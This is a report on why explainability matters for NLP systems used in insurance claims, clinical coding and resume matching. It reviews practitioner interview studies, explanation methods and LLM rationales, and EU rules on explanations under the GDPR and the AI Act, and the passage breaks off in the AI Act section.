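# Why practitioners need explainability in NLP systems for finance, medicine and resume matching

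## Text models in consequential decisions and the people who ask for reasons

Natural language processing (NLP) is software that classifies, searches, summarises or generates human language. Insurers, banks, hospitals and recruiters use it because much of what they know about a person is in text such as claim forms, adjusters' notes, clinical records and resumes. Traditionally, an employee had to read that text and type a few codes into a database before a computer could do much with it. NLP systems now do part of this reading, and their output informs decisions about what to pay on a claim, what to bill for a hospital visit or whom to invite to an interview. Explainability is the ability to say why such a system produced a particular output, in terms a given person can use. Some teams require it before releasing a system.

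The use of text models is spreading quickly. EIOPA, the European insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a developer whose software assigned medical codes with more than 95 percent accuracy in a five-hospital health system and saved its emergency departments over $1 million a year in coding costs.

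### What the systems do

An insurance claim often starts as a few lines of description. To handle it, the insurer needs to know the peril, or cause of loss, such as hail or a burst pipe. Troxler and Schelldorfer (2022), in *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers*, showed how to sort short property-claim descriptions by peril. They also classified car accident reports in English and German, averaging 400 words, by features such as the number of vehicles involved.

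Newer systems extract more from the file. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, used a large language model (LLM), a very large NLP model that generates text and can follow instructions for many tasks, to extract fields from medical records, phone transcripts and adjusters' notes in synthetic claims. The fields included severity (minor, moderate, major or catastrophic) and litigation risk. Grouping claims by the extracted severity before estimating total cost reduced the estimate's error from 6.5% to 4.0%.

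In medicine, a coder translates the clinical note into standard diagnosis codes, which go into the patient's record and onto the bill. The American code book, ICD-10-CM, has about 72,000 billable codes, and one note may need up to 12. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) had LLMs propose the codes and found that many wrong answers were close to the right code. A model might return I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, when the correct code was I11.9, the same disease without heart failure. To correct these errors, they looked up the neighbours of the proposed code in the code book and had an LLM choose among those candidates by comparing them with the note.

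Resume matching means scoring or ranking applicants by comparing the text of a resume with the text of a job posting. In the design that *Mira-Embeddings-V1* (2026) describes, an encoder turns the job posting *q* into a list of numbers, *f(q)*, and each resume *c* into another list, *f(c)*. The software then computes the cosine similarity of the two:

cos(*f(q)*, *f(c)*) = *f(q)* · *f(c)* / (‖*f(q)*‖ ‖*f(c)*‖)

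The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The recruiter sees the resumes in order of that value. *ConFit v3* (2026) instead prompts an LLM with several resumes and a list of mandatory criteria, such as degrees and licences, to rank the resumes from best to worst fit.

### Why people call a text model a black box

Older text models were fairly easy to read. A "bag of words" model counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. A simple classifier on top of it, such as logistic regression, learns one weight *w* for each word and adds up the weights times the counts *x*:

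score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *b* is a constant. Anyone can print the weights and see that "hail" pushes a claim towards storm damage. Even here some care is necessary. As Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Practice*, point out, words that tend to occur together share the credit for a prediction, so each gets a small weight, and a less important word that occurs alone can end up with a larger one.

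A modern model cuts the text into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers. Successive layers then mix each vector with those of the surrounding words, so the numbers for "discharge" in a note about a wound differ from those in a note about leaving hospital. The last layer converts the result into a score or the next word. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes a rule for a word such as "hail" in an insurance claim. Whatever the model has learned about hail is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes, and a person who read every one of them still could not say why the model sorted a particular claim as it did.

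In their technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) distinguish two situations that the term "black box" covers. A closed box is a system from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is a system whose criteria cannot be understood from its structure, even by someone with full access. A hospital that rents an LLM from a vendor may well have both problems, and disclosure would solve only the first.

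*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) stresses that a model's opacity also depends on who is looking, since a developer, a domain expert and a lay user can each fail to understand it in a different way. The opacity is also only partial. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, have extracted millions of recognisable features from a commercial LLM, and Mohammadi and colleagues report that amplifying one of them changed the output predictably. This is progress on the engineering question, but a claims handler could not yet use it to explain a decision to a claimant.

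### Why text is harder to explain than a table

Models that work on tables can be black boxes too. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) counts random forests, a common method for structured data that combines many decision trees, as black boxes. But a table's columns have names that an explanation can use. If a lender's model relies on income and debt, "your debt is high for your income" is a possible reason for refusing a loan. The applicant can understand it and check the figures, and someone else can test whether the model behaves that way.

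Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, contrasts a field such as roof age, which can enter a pricing model directly, with an embedding, the vector an encoder produces from a text or image. Text has no ready-made unit like roof age. A single coordinate of an embedding may have no nameable meaning, and the pricing model uses the coordinates together.

Looking at the words in a text gives limited help in explaining a decision, because a word alone is seldom a reason. Suppose an explanation tool highlights "heart failure" in a clinical note. The note may record that the patient has heart failure, that an examination ruled it out, or that the patient's mother died of it. Only the first supports code I11.0, but the highlighted words are the same in all three. Conversely, two claimants can describe the same injury with hardly a word in common. Job postings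 and resumes also differ systematically in wording, since a posting lists what a future employee must do while a resume describes what someone has done. Who is speaking matters too. Blier-Wong notes that a claimant's account of pain, a doctor's diagnosis and an adjuster's assessment are different kinds of evidence. If an insurer records them all as "confirmed diagnosis", nobody can tell afterwards which injuries a doctor checked.

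One option is to convert the text into named fields and have a simpler model work from those, which is roughly what Lieberthal and colleagues do. The simpler model's output is then as explainable as any other prediction from tabular data, but someone will still ask why the severity field reads "major". Lieberthal and colleagues therefore require the LLM to cite evidence from the documents for each field, so that a person can audit it. They concede that a coherent but wrong entry can still get through when the LLM misinterprets the source.

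### Classifiers and large language models

A classifier is a model that picks one or more classes from a fixed list, such as insurance perils or diagnosis codes. It typically computes a score for each class and returns the highest-scoring class. An LLM produces text one piece at a time, usually choosing each piece at random from the most likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers.

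Classifiers and LLMs overlap in practice, because an LLM can do a classifier's job when prompted. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general-purpose LLMs with a purpose-built matching model. Each LLM receives a prompt to act as a neutral evaluator of a resume against a job description and return a numerical score. The purpose-built model returns a score from 1 to 5. A recruiter who saw only the scores could not tell which kind of system produced them.

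Classifiers and LLMs differ more in how their outputs can be explained. With a classifier, an analyst can delete a word, run the model again and see how far the score moves. Several feature attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution, are based on this idea. With an LLM, the user can also ask for a reason and get one in fluent prose. This rationale is much easier to read than a column of numbers, but it is also generated text, and its fluency is no evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the score.

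### What the words mean, and what an explanation covers

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works, apart from any single output. The word-counting model above is interpretable, so its individual outputs are also explainable. An output can be explainable even if the model isn't interpretable. For example, an analyst may find out why a large network rejected one claim without understanding how the network works.

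*Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), distinguishes explainability from interpretability in the same way. But *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, which is close to the reverse. ISO/IEC uses "explainability" for everything. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) finds the same split among researchers. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explainable NLP, and seven treated the terms as interchangeable.

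The definition of "explainable" matters because people have to rely on it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points to clinical and regulatory reviewers, who may ask what a claim about a model means. A supplier who promises an "explainable" product might be offering a model that people can inspect, or one they can't, with an added tool that generates explanations of its outputs, so buyers should ask which it is. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that the honest answer to whether a model is explainable will often be "to a certain extent", and that the acceptable extent depends on the use and on who is asking.

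The word "reason" is also ambiguous. ISO/IEC accepts as an explanation either the considerations that led the system to its decision or considerations that would be enough to support that decision, whether or not they played any part in it. A recruiter might be content with the second kind, but someone looking for a fault in the software needs the first.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular resume scored 2 out of 5. A global explanation describes how the model generally produces its outputs, for instance by listing the factors that carry the most weight across all resumes. Neither can replace the other, because a model that relies on sensible factors overall may still misjudge one oddly worded resume, and a plausible reason for one rejection does not show that the model handles other resumes well.

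Even a correct local explanation describes the model, but people easily mistake it for a statement about the world. Using the example of a rejected borrower, Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system refused credit from why the borrower is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from a stand-in for the real cause, so a true answer to the first question may help little with the second.

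### The five parties who ask

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, sorts the people who need explanations into developers, business owners, decision-makers, affected people and regulators. In finance the job of checking a model falls largely to validators, who under the guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues review must be independent of the people who developed it. For decisions about claims, patients and applicants, five parties matter most:

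- The developer wants to find out why the system makes mistakes and to fix them.
- The validator wants to judge whether the model is sound and suits its intended use.
- The professional who uses the output, such as a claims handler, doctor or recruiter, wants to decide whether to follow it or overrule it in the case at hand.
- The person affected wants to contest the decision, or to learn what would change it.
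- The regulator or court wants to establish whether the system and the decision complied with the law.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations mainly with developers, validators and regulators, and local explanations with individual customers. This is roughly right, but a developer investigating a single bad output also needs a local explanation, as does a doctor treating a particular patient.

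A single explanation, even suitably reworded, may not serve everyone who asks for one. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) observes that researchers often developed explanation methods without a specific use in mind, or mainly to help developers and other researchers inspect models. The parties' interests also conflict. ISO/IEC accepts that an explanation for an end user may favour what that person can understand and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings, which would defeat a developer's purpose. Martens and colleagues consider a lender that tells a rejected applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant now knows what to aim for, but the lender has revealed its cut-off, which it may regard as a trade secret. A validator who read the same sentence would learn very little about how the model treats anyone else.

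## What practitioners say they need explanations for

Several research teams have interviewed developers about which of their projects needed explanations and what for. The most relevant study for text systems is by Dhaini and colleagues, three of them at the Technical University of Munich and one at the software company SAP. Explainability was a main requirement in the work of 7 of their 15 interviewees, and the study's examples are finance, medicine and resume matching. Each example comes from very few interviewees, so it matters who they were.

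### The interviewees

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 experts working in nine countries, ten in industry and five at universities. They had contacted 94 people, of whom 14 agreed to an interview, and found one more through a referral. They looked for people with at least two years' experience and considered only those who had worked on explainability or interpretability as well as NLP. They sent the questions in advance and held the interviews over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024. They asked how people defined explainability and interpretability, why they used explanation methods, which ones they used, whether those methods were good enough, and what obstacles they faced.

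The researchers analysed the answers using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts with codes, group the codes into themes, and revise both as they read on. The researcher's judgement is part of the analysis, so another team could arrive at different themes from the same transcripts. Sorting people's motives into categories takes much more interpretation than recording whether someone called explainability a requirement.

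### A requirement for seven, a feature for five

The question was whether explainability had been a requirement in the person's past or current projects, an additional feature, or neither. A requirement was defined as essential to the system, and a feature as something that improved users' experience and trust. Seven people said it was a requirement, five said it was a feature, and three had not considered it as either.

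Dhaini and colleagues identify four of the seven by sector:

| Interviewee | Job and employer | Sector of the requirement | Motive for using explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | Machine learning and NLP engineer, medium-sized US software company | Resume matching | Debugging the model |
| I10 | Staff data scientist, large order and delivery platform in Germany | Medicine | Users' lack of trust and understanding |
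| I14 | AI model steward, large financial services company in Canada | Finance | Users' lack of trust and understanding |
| I15 | Data scientist, large software company in Germany | Finance | Users' need to understand predictions; improving performance |

I10 gave the fullest account. On a project that used medical data, explainability was "a definite requirement" because the users wanted to see which features the model based its decisions on. I10 also mentioned insurance and financial projects, where explanations had helped show why a model accepted or rejected a claim. For the other three, the published paper gives the sector and the motive, but not what the requirement consisted of, who imposed it, or whether anyone would have stopped a release that failed to meet it.

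Dhaini and colleagues present the four cases as examples of explainability becoming a requirement where the stakes are high. This is plausible, but their data can't really test it, because there are no low-stakes projects to compare these four with. The other interviewees included people who worked on detecting depression, hate speech and misinformation, but Dhaini and colleagues don't report which of them called explainability a requirement.

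### To justify, control, improve or discover

To sort the motives, Dhaini and colleagues used a scheme that Adadi and Berrada published in 2018, which distinguishes four purposes of an explanation:

- to justify an output to someone who has to accept it, such as a user, a client or a regulator;
- to control the system, by finding its errors and keeping it accountable;
- to improve its performance;
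- to discover something new about the subject from what the model has learned.

Justification was a motive for thirteen of the fifteen interviewees, and the only kind of motive for nine of them. Among these nine, two university researchers (I1 and I5) wanted transparency and user trust, and a third (I2) wanted stakeholders to accept the system. I7, a data scientist at a US software company, wanted people to have confidence in the outputs. I11, who worked on misinformation, thought explanations would make it easier to write policies and moderation rules. The other four also wanted something else, which was debugging for I4, I9 and I13 and better performance for I15. Justification was not a motive for I3, who wanted to debug, or for I8, who wanted to ensure accountability.

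Much of this justification is meant to get a product accepted. I4, who works for an AI consultancy, described clients such as doctors and patients who "fear" a model that gives no reasons, and said explanations were needed "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". A plausible explanation can reassure a nervous client even if it is unfaithful to the model, but an unfaithful explanation would not help with debugging.

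I10 and I14 spoke about users who did not trust or understand the system, while I3, the only source for resume matching, spoke about debugging. That motive did not involve the recruiters who read the ranking or the applicants who are turned down. The explainability requirement on I3's project may still have come from a customer or a lawyer, even if I3's own motive was debugging. But the study gives no evidence that anyone in resume matching wanted explanations for the sake of applicants.

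Only one person, I6, who is not among the four in the table, cited regulatory compliance as a motive. That is surprising for a list that includes finance and medicine. Perhaps legal demands reach developers indirectly, through a client or manager who asks for an explainable model, and the developers then report that request as their motive.

The categories are also less precise than the counts suggest. I12's motives included "knowledge extraction", which sounds like discovery, but Dhaini and colleagues filed it under justification and put nobody under discovery. Their summary of motives lists debugging for I3, I4, I9 and I13, but their text also cites I6 and I7 (who work on machine translation) and I14 (who does legal work) as wanting to understand unexpected outputs in order to debug. With those three included, at least seven of the fifteen practitioners wanted explanations for debugging.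 Justification is still the more common motive, but by a smaller margin than the summary suggests.

### What they wanted from an explanation, and whether they got it

The interviewees mainly wanted an explanation to be faithful, "so that it actually reflects what the model does" (I5), and easy to understand, for instance by showing the features that mattered most to a decision (I9). Some also wanted help with debugging, such as a pointer to the data samples behind a wrong decision (I2).

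When a model is complicated, a simple explanation is less faithful because it has to leave out most of what the model did. Dhaini and colleagues expect lay users to care more about simplicity and developers more about faithfulness. If so, a team that wants to win over users will be tempted to give up some faithfulness, and the users would find it hard to notice.

All fifteen had used SHAP or LIME, two widely used feature attribution methods. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals, and four said they were. The paper doesn't break these answers down by sector or employer, but since only four people were satisfied, at least three of the seven with a requirement to supply explanations were not, and neither were at least six of the ten who worked in industry. Some teams therefore had to supply explanations with tools that their own specialists considered inadequate. The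 specialists' reasons ranged from a lack of agreed tests for explanations to the amount of computation they take.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got more favourable answers to a different question. They asked 34 users of explanation methods how much the method had helped on a recent project. Of these, 44% said it had helped significantly and 32% said moderately, while one person said it had not helped at all. These results are compatible with the dissatisfaction that Dhaini and colleagues found, since a method can help and still fall short of what the job requires. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

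Respondents to this survey could choose several goals. Trust (59%) and debugging (53%) were again common, and compliance was again rare, at 9%, or three people. But understanding patterns in a dataset, which is close to discovery, was as common as trust. The difference may come from who answered, since 71% of the 34 respondents were academics and only 18% worked in industry. Researchers often study a dataset for its own sake, while a claims department mostly needs to sort claims.

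### How much the study can support

The evidence from Dhaini and colleagues comes from one person for resume matching, one for medicine and two for finance. None of them worked for a hospital or a recruiter. I10, the interviewee for medicine, worked for a delivery platform at the time of the interview, so the medical project was probably from an earlier job or a side project. These people can report that a requirement existed, but they are less reliable sources on why a doctor or a recruiter wanted it.

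We also can't estimate from this sample how common such requirements are. The researchers selected people for their experience with explainability, and teams that don't need explanations are less likely to employ such people. Only about one in six of those contacted took part, and they may have been the ones who cared most about the topic. Both effects should raise the share who report a requirement, yet eight of the fifteen did not report one.

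The published percentages (46.6% for a requirement, 73% for dissatisfaction) include the five university researchers as well as the practitioners. All four people in the table work in industry, so between four and seven of the ten practitioners had a requirement. The number of practitioners is also slightly uncertain, because the list of participants has ten people from industry, but the discussion of limitations mentions nine practitioners and six people from research institutions. The difference is probably due to I9, who worked at a start-up described as a research and development lab and could count as either.

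Dhaini and colleagues note that most of the reported uses were classification tasks, to which SHAP and LIME are best suited. The answers are therefore mainly about classifiers, and the researchers plan a separate study of practitioners who use LLMs. The findings also rely entirely on the interviewees' own accounts, since nobody inspected contracts, specifications or finished products. A developer who calls something a requirement may mean that the client refused to pay without it or that the team thought it important.

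The study shows that people in all three sectors have worked on text systems for which they said explainability was essential. This establishes that such cases exist, but other interviews are more informative about how typical they are and what happens to the explanations once a team has built them.

### Interviews beyond text systems

Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Nine participants worked for suppliers of AI systems, four in the car industry and one for a policymaking agency. None worked for a hospital or a recruiter. A data engineer who built explainable systems for insurance came closest to working in finance, medicine or resume matching. Only some participants specialised in text.

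When the interviewers asked where the need for explainability came from, four of the 14 participants, including the insurance engineer and two people in the car industry, described it as a legal or regulatory requirement in their current work. Others cited customers who wanted to understand a recommendation before acting on it, the risks of the system, or an ethical duty to check for bias. In the Munich study, only one of 15 people mentioned compliance. The difference may be due to the question, because people asked for their motivation tend to describe what they hope to achieve, while people asked how a need arises are more likely to name whoever imposed it. With samples this small, the difference could also be chance.

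Habiba and colleagues found the same gap between technical and non-technical audiences. Their participants used SHAP and LIME to explain models to technical colleagues but had no standard way to explain them to end users, and ten described communicating with non-technical people as difficult. One participant said that the business leader still has to approve the decision, so if only engineers can read the explanation, that person has to approve it without understanding it.

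Asked about the drawbacks of explainability, seven participants saw a trade-off with accuracy, six saw one with speed or computing resources, and nine raised concerns about security or privacy. One of the nine gave the example of a system that detects fraudulent car insurance claims, where a detailed explanation of why a claim looked fraudulent could teach other fraudsters what to avoid. He accepted that an honest claimant who had been flagged might still be owed some explanation. A requirement for explainability therefore can't mean that an insurer gives everyone the full explanation. The investigator might see all of it and the claimant only part.

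In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, including banks and healthcare companies. They divided the people involved into those who build a model, those who look for faults in it (such as domain experts, product managers and auditors) and those who use its output. They found three broad goals for interpretability: to check and improve the model, to support decisions and learn from the model, and to gain trust.

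Some of their examples are much more specific than any in the later study of text systems. The head of AI at a bank explained that a representative who refuses a business loan must be able to justify the refusal to the customer. The representatives also wanted to grant more loans, so they looked for explanations that would help them turn a refusal into an approval. A data scientist who worked on a model for intensive care doubted that doctors would ever use a black box, and said that doctors look at about five things and would have no use for a ranking of 200 features. The explanation had to cover factors that a doctor could act on, and identifying them took several discussions.

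Some participants also wanted explanations for discovery. One had built a model of failing oil pumps so that engineers could learn which factor caused a failure and prevent the next one. Another modelled why customers return to a social media service and cared more about the factors than about accurate predictions. Nobody in the Munich study fell under discovery, but given these cases, that more likely reflects its sample, or how the researchers sorted the answers, than practitioners in general.

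I10 and I14 seem to mean trust in the model when they say that users lack trust. Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed were just as concerned with whether coworkers trusted the team that built the model. One practitioner in banking described years of supplying plots and information to the internal audit, legal and compliance departments. Once those departments trusted his work, he had more freedom in the types of model he could use. A few participants suggested that including an explanation at all was enough to signal diligence, whether or not it could account for a particular decision. That signal benefits the team, but it would be a poor reason for a patient or an applicant to feel better protected.

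### Stated purposes and actual use

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) found in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* that users did not receive most of the explanations, although one would expect them to if justification to users is the main motive. They spoke to about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams had not yet adopted explanation methods. The other thirty or so discussed how their organisations used such methods.

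The data scientists without explanation methods hoped to use them to debug models, monitor them after release, conduct internal audits and give reasons to the people affected. One company wanted to show customers how it reached its underwriting decisions. Organisations that did use explanations mostly gave them to machine learning engineers, who checked the model before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments. Engineers received the explanations in five, including the only one in healthcare, a model concerned with access to Medicare. The other three gave explanations to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, so none of the eight gave them to the borrower, policyholder or patient.

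The organisations' explanations often disagreed with what domain experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern in the data. This made them useful to engineers looking for faults but awkward to show to customers. Some kinds of explanation also took too long to compute while a user was waiting, and some risked revealing private data from the training set. Several interviewees were unsure why their organisation wanted explanations. One said that senior management had strongly promoted explainability, and at times it became a formality.

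These interviews took place before LLMs were in wide use and mostly concerned other kinds of data, so the proportions may well have changed. The proportions also depend on what people told the researchers, but interviewees who already used explanation methods were describing actual recipients, which are harder to embellish than motives. The thirteen interviewees in Dhaini and colleagues' study who wanted to justify outputs may be entirely sincere, even if engineers read most of the explanations their systems produce. In I3's case, the person who motivates the explanation is also its likely recipient.

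### What changes with large language models

The newer studies include people who work with LLMs, and the evidence is best for finance. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025. Some used or built LLM tools, such as assistants that answer questions from internal documents. The participants ranked five considerations (accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed) and explained their rankings.

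Most practitioners treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions, while ease of understanding decided whether anybody adopted the tool. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability, "you would just not get the approval". This supports the Munich study's finding on finance and adds the consequence of failing to provide explainability, which that study lacked. This finding probably doesn't hold everywhere. The sample leans towards European institutions, and a participant in an Asian market with weaker regulation said that questions about how a model works rarely came up.

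The interviews also suggest that LLMs change what people want to see. For a credit model, accuracy meant few wrong predictions, while for a document assistant it meant that the answer came from the source document and the LLM had not made it up. A user can check this by opening the document, without learning how the model works internally. For many uses of an LLM, pointing to the source may be more valuable than explaining the model's internals, but it works only where a document contains the answer. For example, a citation can show where a resume mentions a nursing licence, but not why the applicant scored 2 out of 5.

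Some teams also use LLMs to explain other models. One participant recalled having to turn SHAP plots into a narrative by hand because business colleagues could not understand them. Another used an LLM to put such values into plain language. This helps with the communication problem raised in all of these interviews, but it adds a step where the explanation can go wrong. Evite and colleagues report that one participant, who warned that an LLM's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, checked the results by hand.

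A larger survey also found demand for sources. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) questioned 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 who work on AI policy. For a simple request for information, all three groups most often chose sources, an explanation and an indication of confidence as the most useful forms of transparency. When the builders then imagined choosing a model to buy, the share who wanted at least one item about governance, such as an independent audit or information on the training data, rose from 56% to 77%. This suggests that developers need different information to approve a model than to judge a single answer, and that asking what they need "in general" will give unclear results.

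Just over half of the builders (53%) said current practice reflected their needs very well, against 28% of users. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to builders' influence over what gets built. That fits the 2019 finding that engineers were the main audience. The comparison is loose because the survey covered transparency broadly, including privacy policies and labels on AI output, and its users were people who use tools such as chatbots. People whose claims or applications are assessed by an LLM may never see the tool.

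There is less evidence from outside finance. The practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) included people who build LLM products for healthcare and legal services, but the study focused on how they evaluate outputs rather than on explanations. None of these newer studies specifically covers resume matching, so I3 remains the only source from that field.

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems in which several LLM agents divide up a task. To debug these systems, they needed to reconstruct a sequence of events: what information an agent fetched, which tool it picked and why, and what information it had when it acted. They asked for logs and step-by-step traces, because a word-by-word attribution for one output would not show this. For users, they suggested something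 simpler, such as a clear statement of what the system can't do. One participant thought it was too early to offer users much transparency.

The "catch-22" of the title is about timing. One participant argued that a business needs transparency to rely on such a system for long, but prospective customers first want proof that the system works. Another said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. Naik and colleagues did not study high-stakes sectors, where a customer may well insist on explanations from the start. But if the pattern is more general, some of the eight people in the Munich study who treated explainability as a feature or did not consider it may have been describing systems that nobody yet depended on.

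## How a need for reasons becomes a requirement

A team can want explanations for years and still release systems without them. Explainability becomes a requirement when someone who can stop the system or make it worthless insists on it. This happens in four main ways.

| Route | Who makes the demand | When | If the team can't meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Legislators, then regulators, courts and the people affected | Before sale, or when a person asks about a decision | The supplier may not sell the system, or an authority orders disclosure or imposes a fine |
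| Validator's veto | A validator inside the organisation | Before release and after major changes | The system stays in testing or goes out with restrictions |
| Refusal by professionals | Claims handlers, doctors, recruiters | During a pilot or after release | Staff ignore the output, and the organisation drops the tool or forces it on them |
| Client's terms | The organisation that buys the system | In the tender, the contract and the acceptance tests | The supplier loses the sale or doesn't get paid |

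### Validators, professionals and clients

Validation is most formal in banks, because banking supervisors expect it. Validators want reasons because accuracy figures can mislead. Suppose a model predicts almost perfectly which claims an insurer will reject, but does so by recognising a phrase that adjusters add to the file after deciding. It would pass an accuracy test on old files but fail on new claims, which don't contain the phrase yet. An explanation that identified the phrase would expose the fault before release. A validator who can't get an explanation may still approve the system for a narrower use, such as sorting claims by urgency.

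Professionals usually can't formally veto a tool, but they can decline to use it, as one of Hong and colleagues' interviewees expected intensive-care doctors to do. Their demand for explanations tends to emerge late, after the team has spent most of its budget, and the first sign may be low use. Some developers call explainability a feature and others call it a requirement, possibly in part because the first group has not yet run a pilot.

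Clients can make the demand much earlier by writing it into a contract. They often have to, because they can't explain a score they bought without the supplier's help. Useful terms would cover the factors behind each output, how long the supplier keeps its logs, and notice of model changes. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small employer that rents an LLM on standard terms probably can't, and has to choose another product or limit what it uses the LLM for.

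A legal duty to explain remains even if all of these people waive their demands. Legal duties also cause many of those demands, since a client that must give its customers an explanation will require one from its supplier.

### The GDPR and the right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in every sector. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

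Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. "An explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding as an article is. For years, people could therefore argue that the GDPR required only a general description of the system. The recital's examples of such decisions are an automatic refusal of online credit and e-recruiting without human intervention.

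Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have made these articles much more demanding. The first, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, the lenders, made the decisions.

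The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed the gap by holding that the scoring is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, says the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The case then returned to the German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

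A company therefore can't escape the duty just by having an employee click "approve". The duty depends on how much that employee relies on the score, which the company can estimate from how often staff depart from it and what else they look at. The ruling concerned credit agencies, but its reasoning seems to apply to a supplier that scores resumes for employers, if recruiters rarely look past the top of the ranking.

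The second ruling settled what the explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and the court responsible for enforcement asked the CJEU what the company had to do. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

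Because of the word "actually", a reason that merely supports the decision, which ISO/IEC accepts, would not satisfy the CJEU. A generated rationale presumably wouldn't either, unless the company could show that the rationale reflects what produced the score. So European law already requires some faithfulness, at least for automated decisions about people.

The explanation must also be intelligible. Sending the person the algorithm is not enough, and neither, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, is a detailed description of every step. The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is fairly simple with a table, because the lender can change the income figure and run the model again, but with text someone first has to decide what counts as different data. "Your resume does not mention a current nursing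 licence" describes a factual difference that an applicant can act on. "You would have scored higher if you had written 'led' instead of 'helped'" may be just as true of the model, but it mostly reveals a defect in the model.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The company can't simply refuse to disclose it, as SCHUFA did. A national law that excludes access whenever it would reveal a trade secret is incompatible with the GDPR.

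Requests under Article 15 arrive after the decision, but a company has to prepare for them before it releases the model, because it can't reconstruct what the model did with a particular text unless it has kept the text, the model version and the output. If it fails to answer a request, the data protection authority or a court can order it to, and the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Twelve days after the ruling, without waiting for complaints, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members aware of the right of access in credit scoring.

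### The AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, which regulates the use of personal data, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. Its main duties concern systems that it classifies as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to interpret and disregard the output, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Both articles therefore benefit the recruiter or loan officer but give the applicant nothing directly.

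The applicant's right is in Article 86. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page sets it out, a person can obtain an explanation from the deployer if three conditions hold:

- the deployer made a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act;
- the decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones;
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

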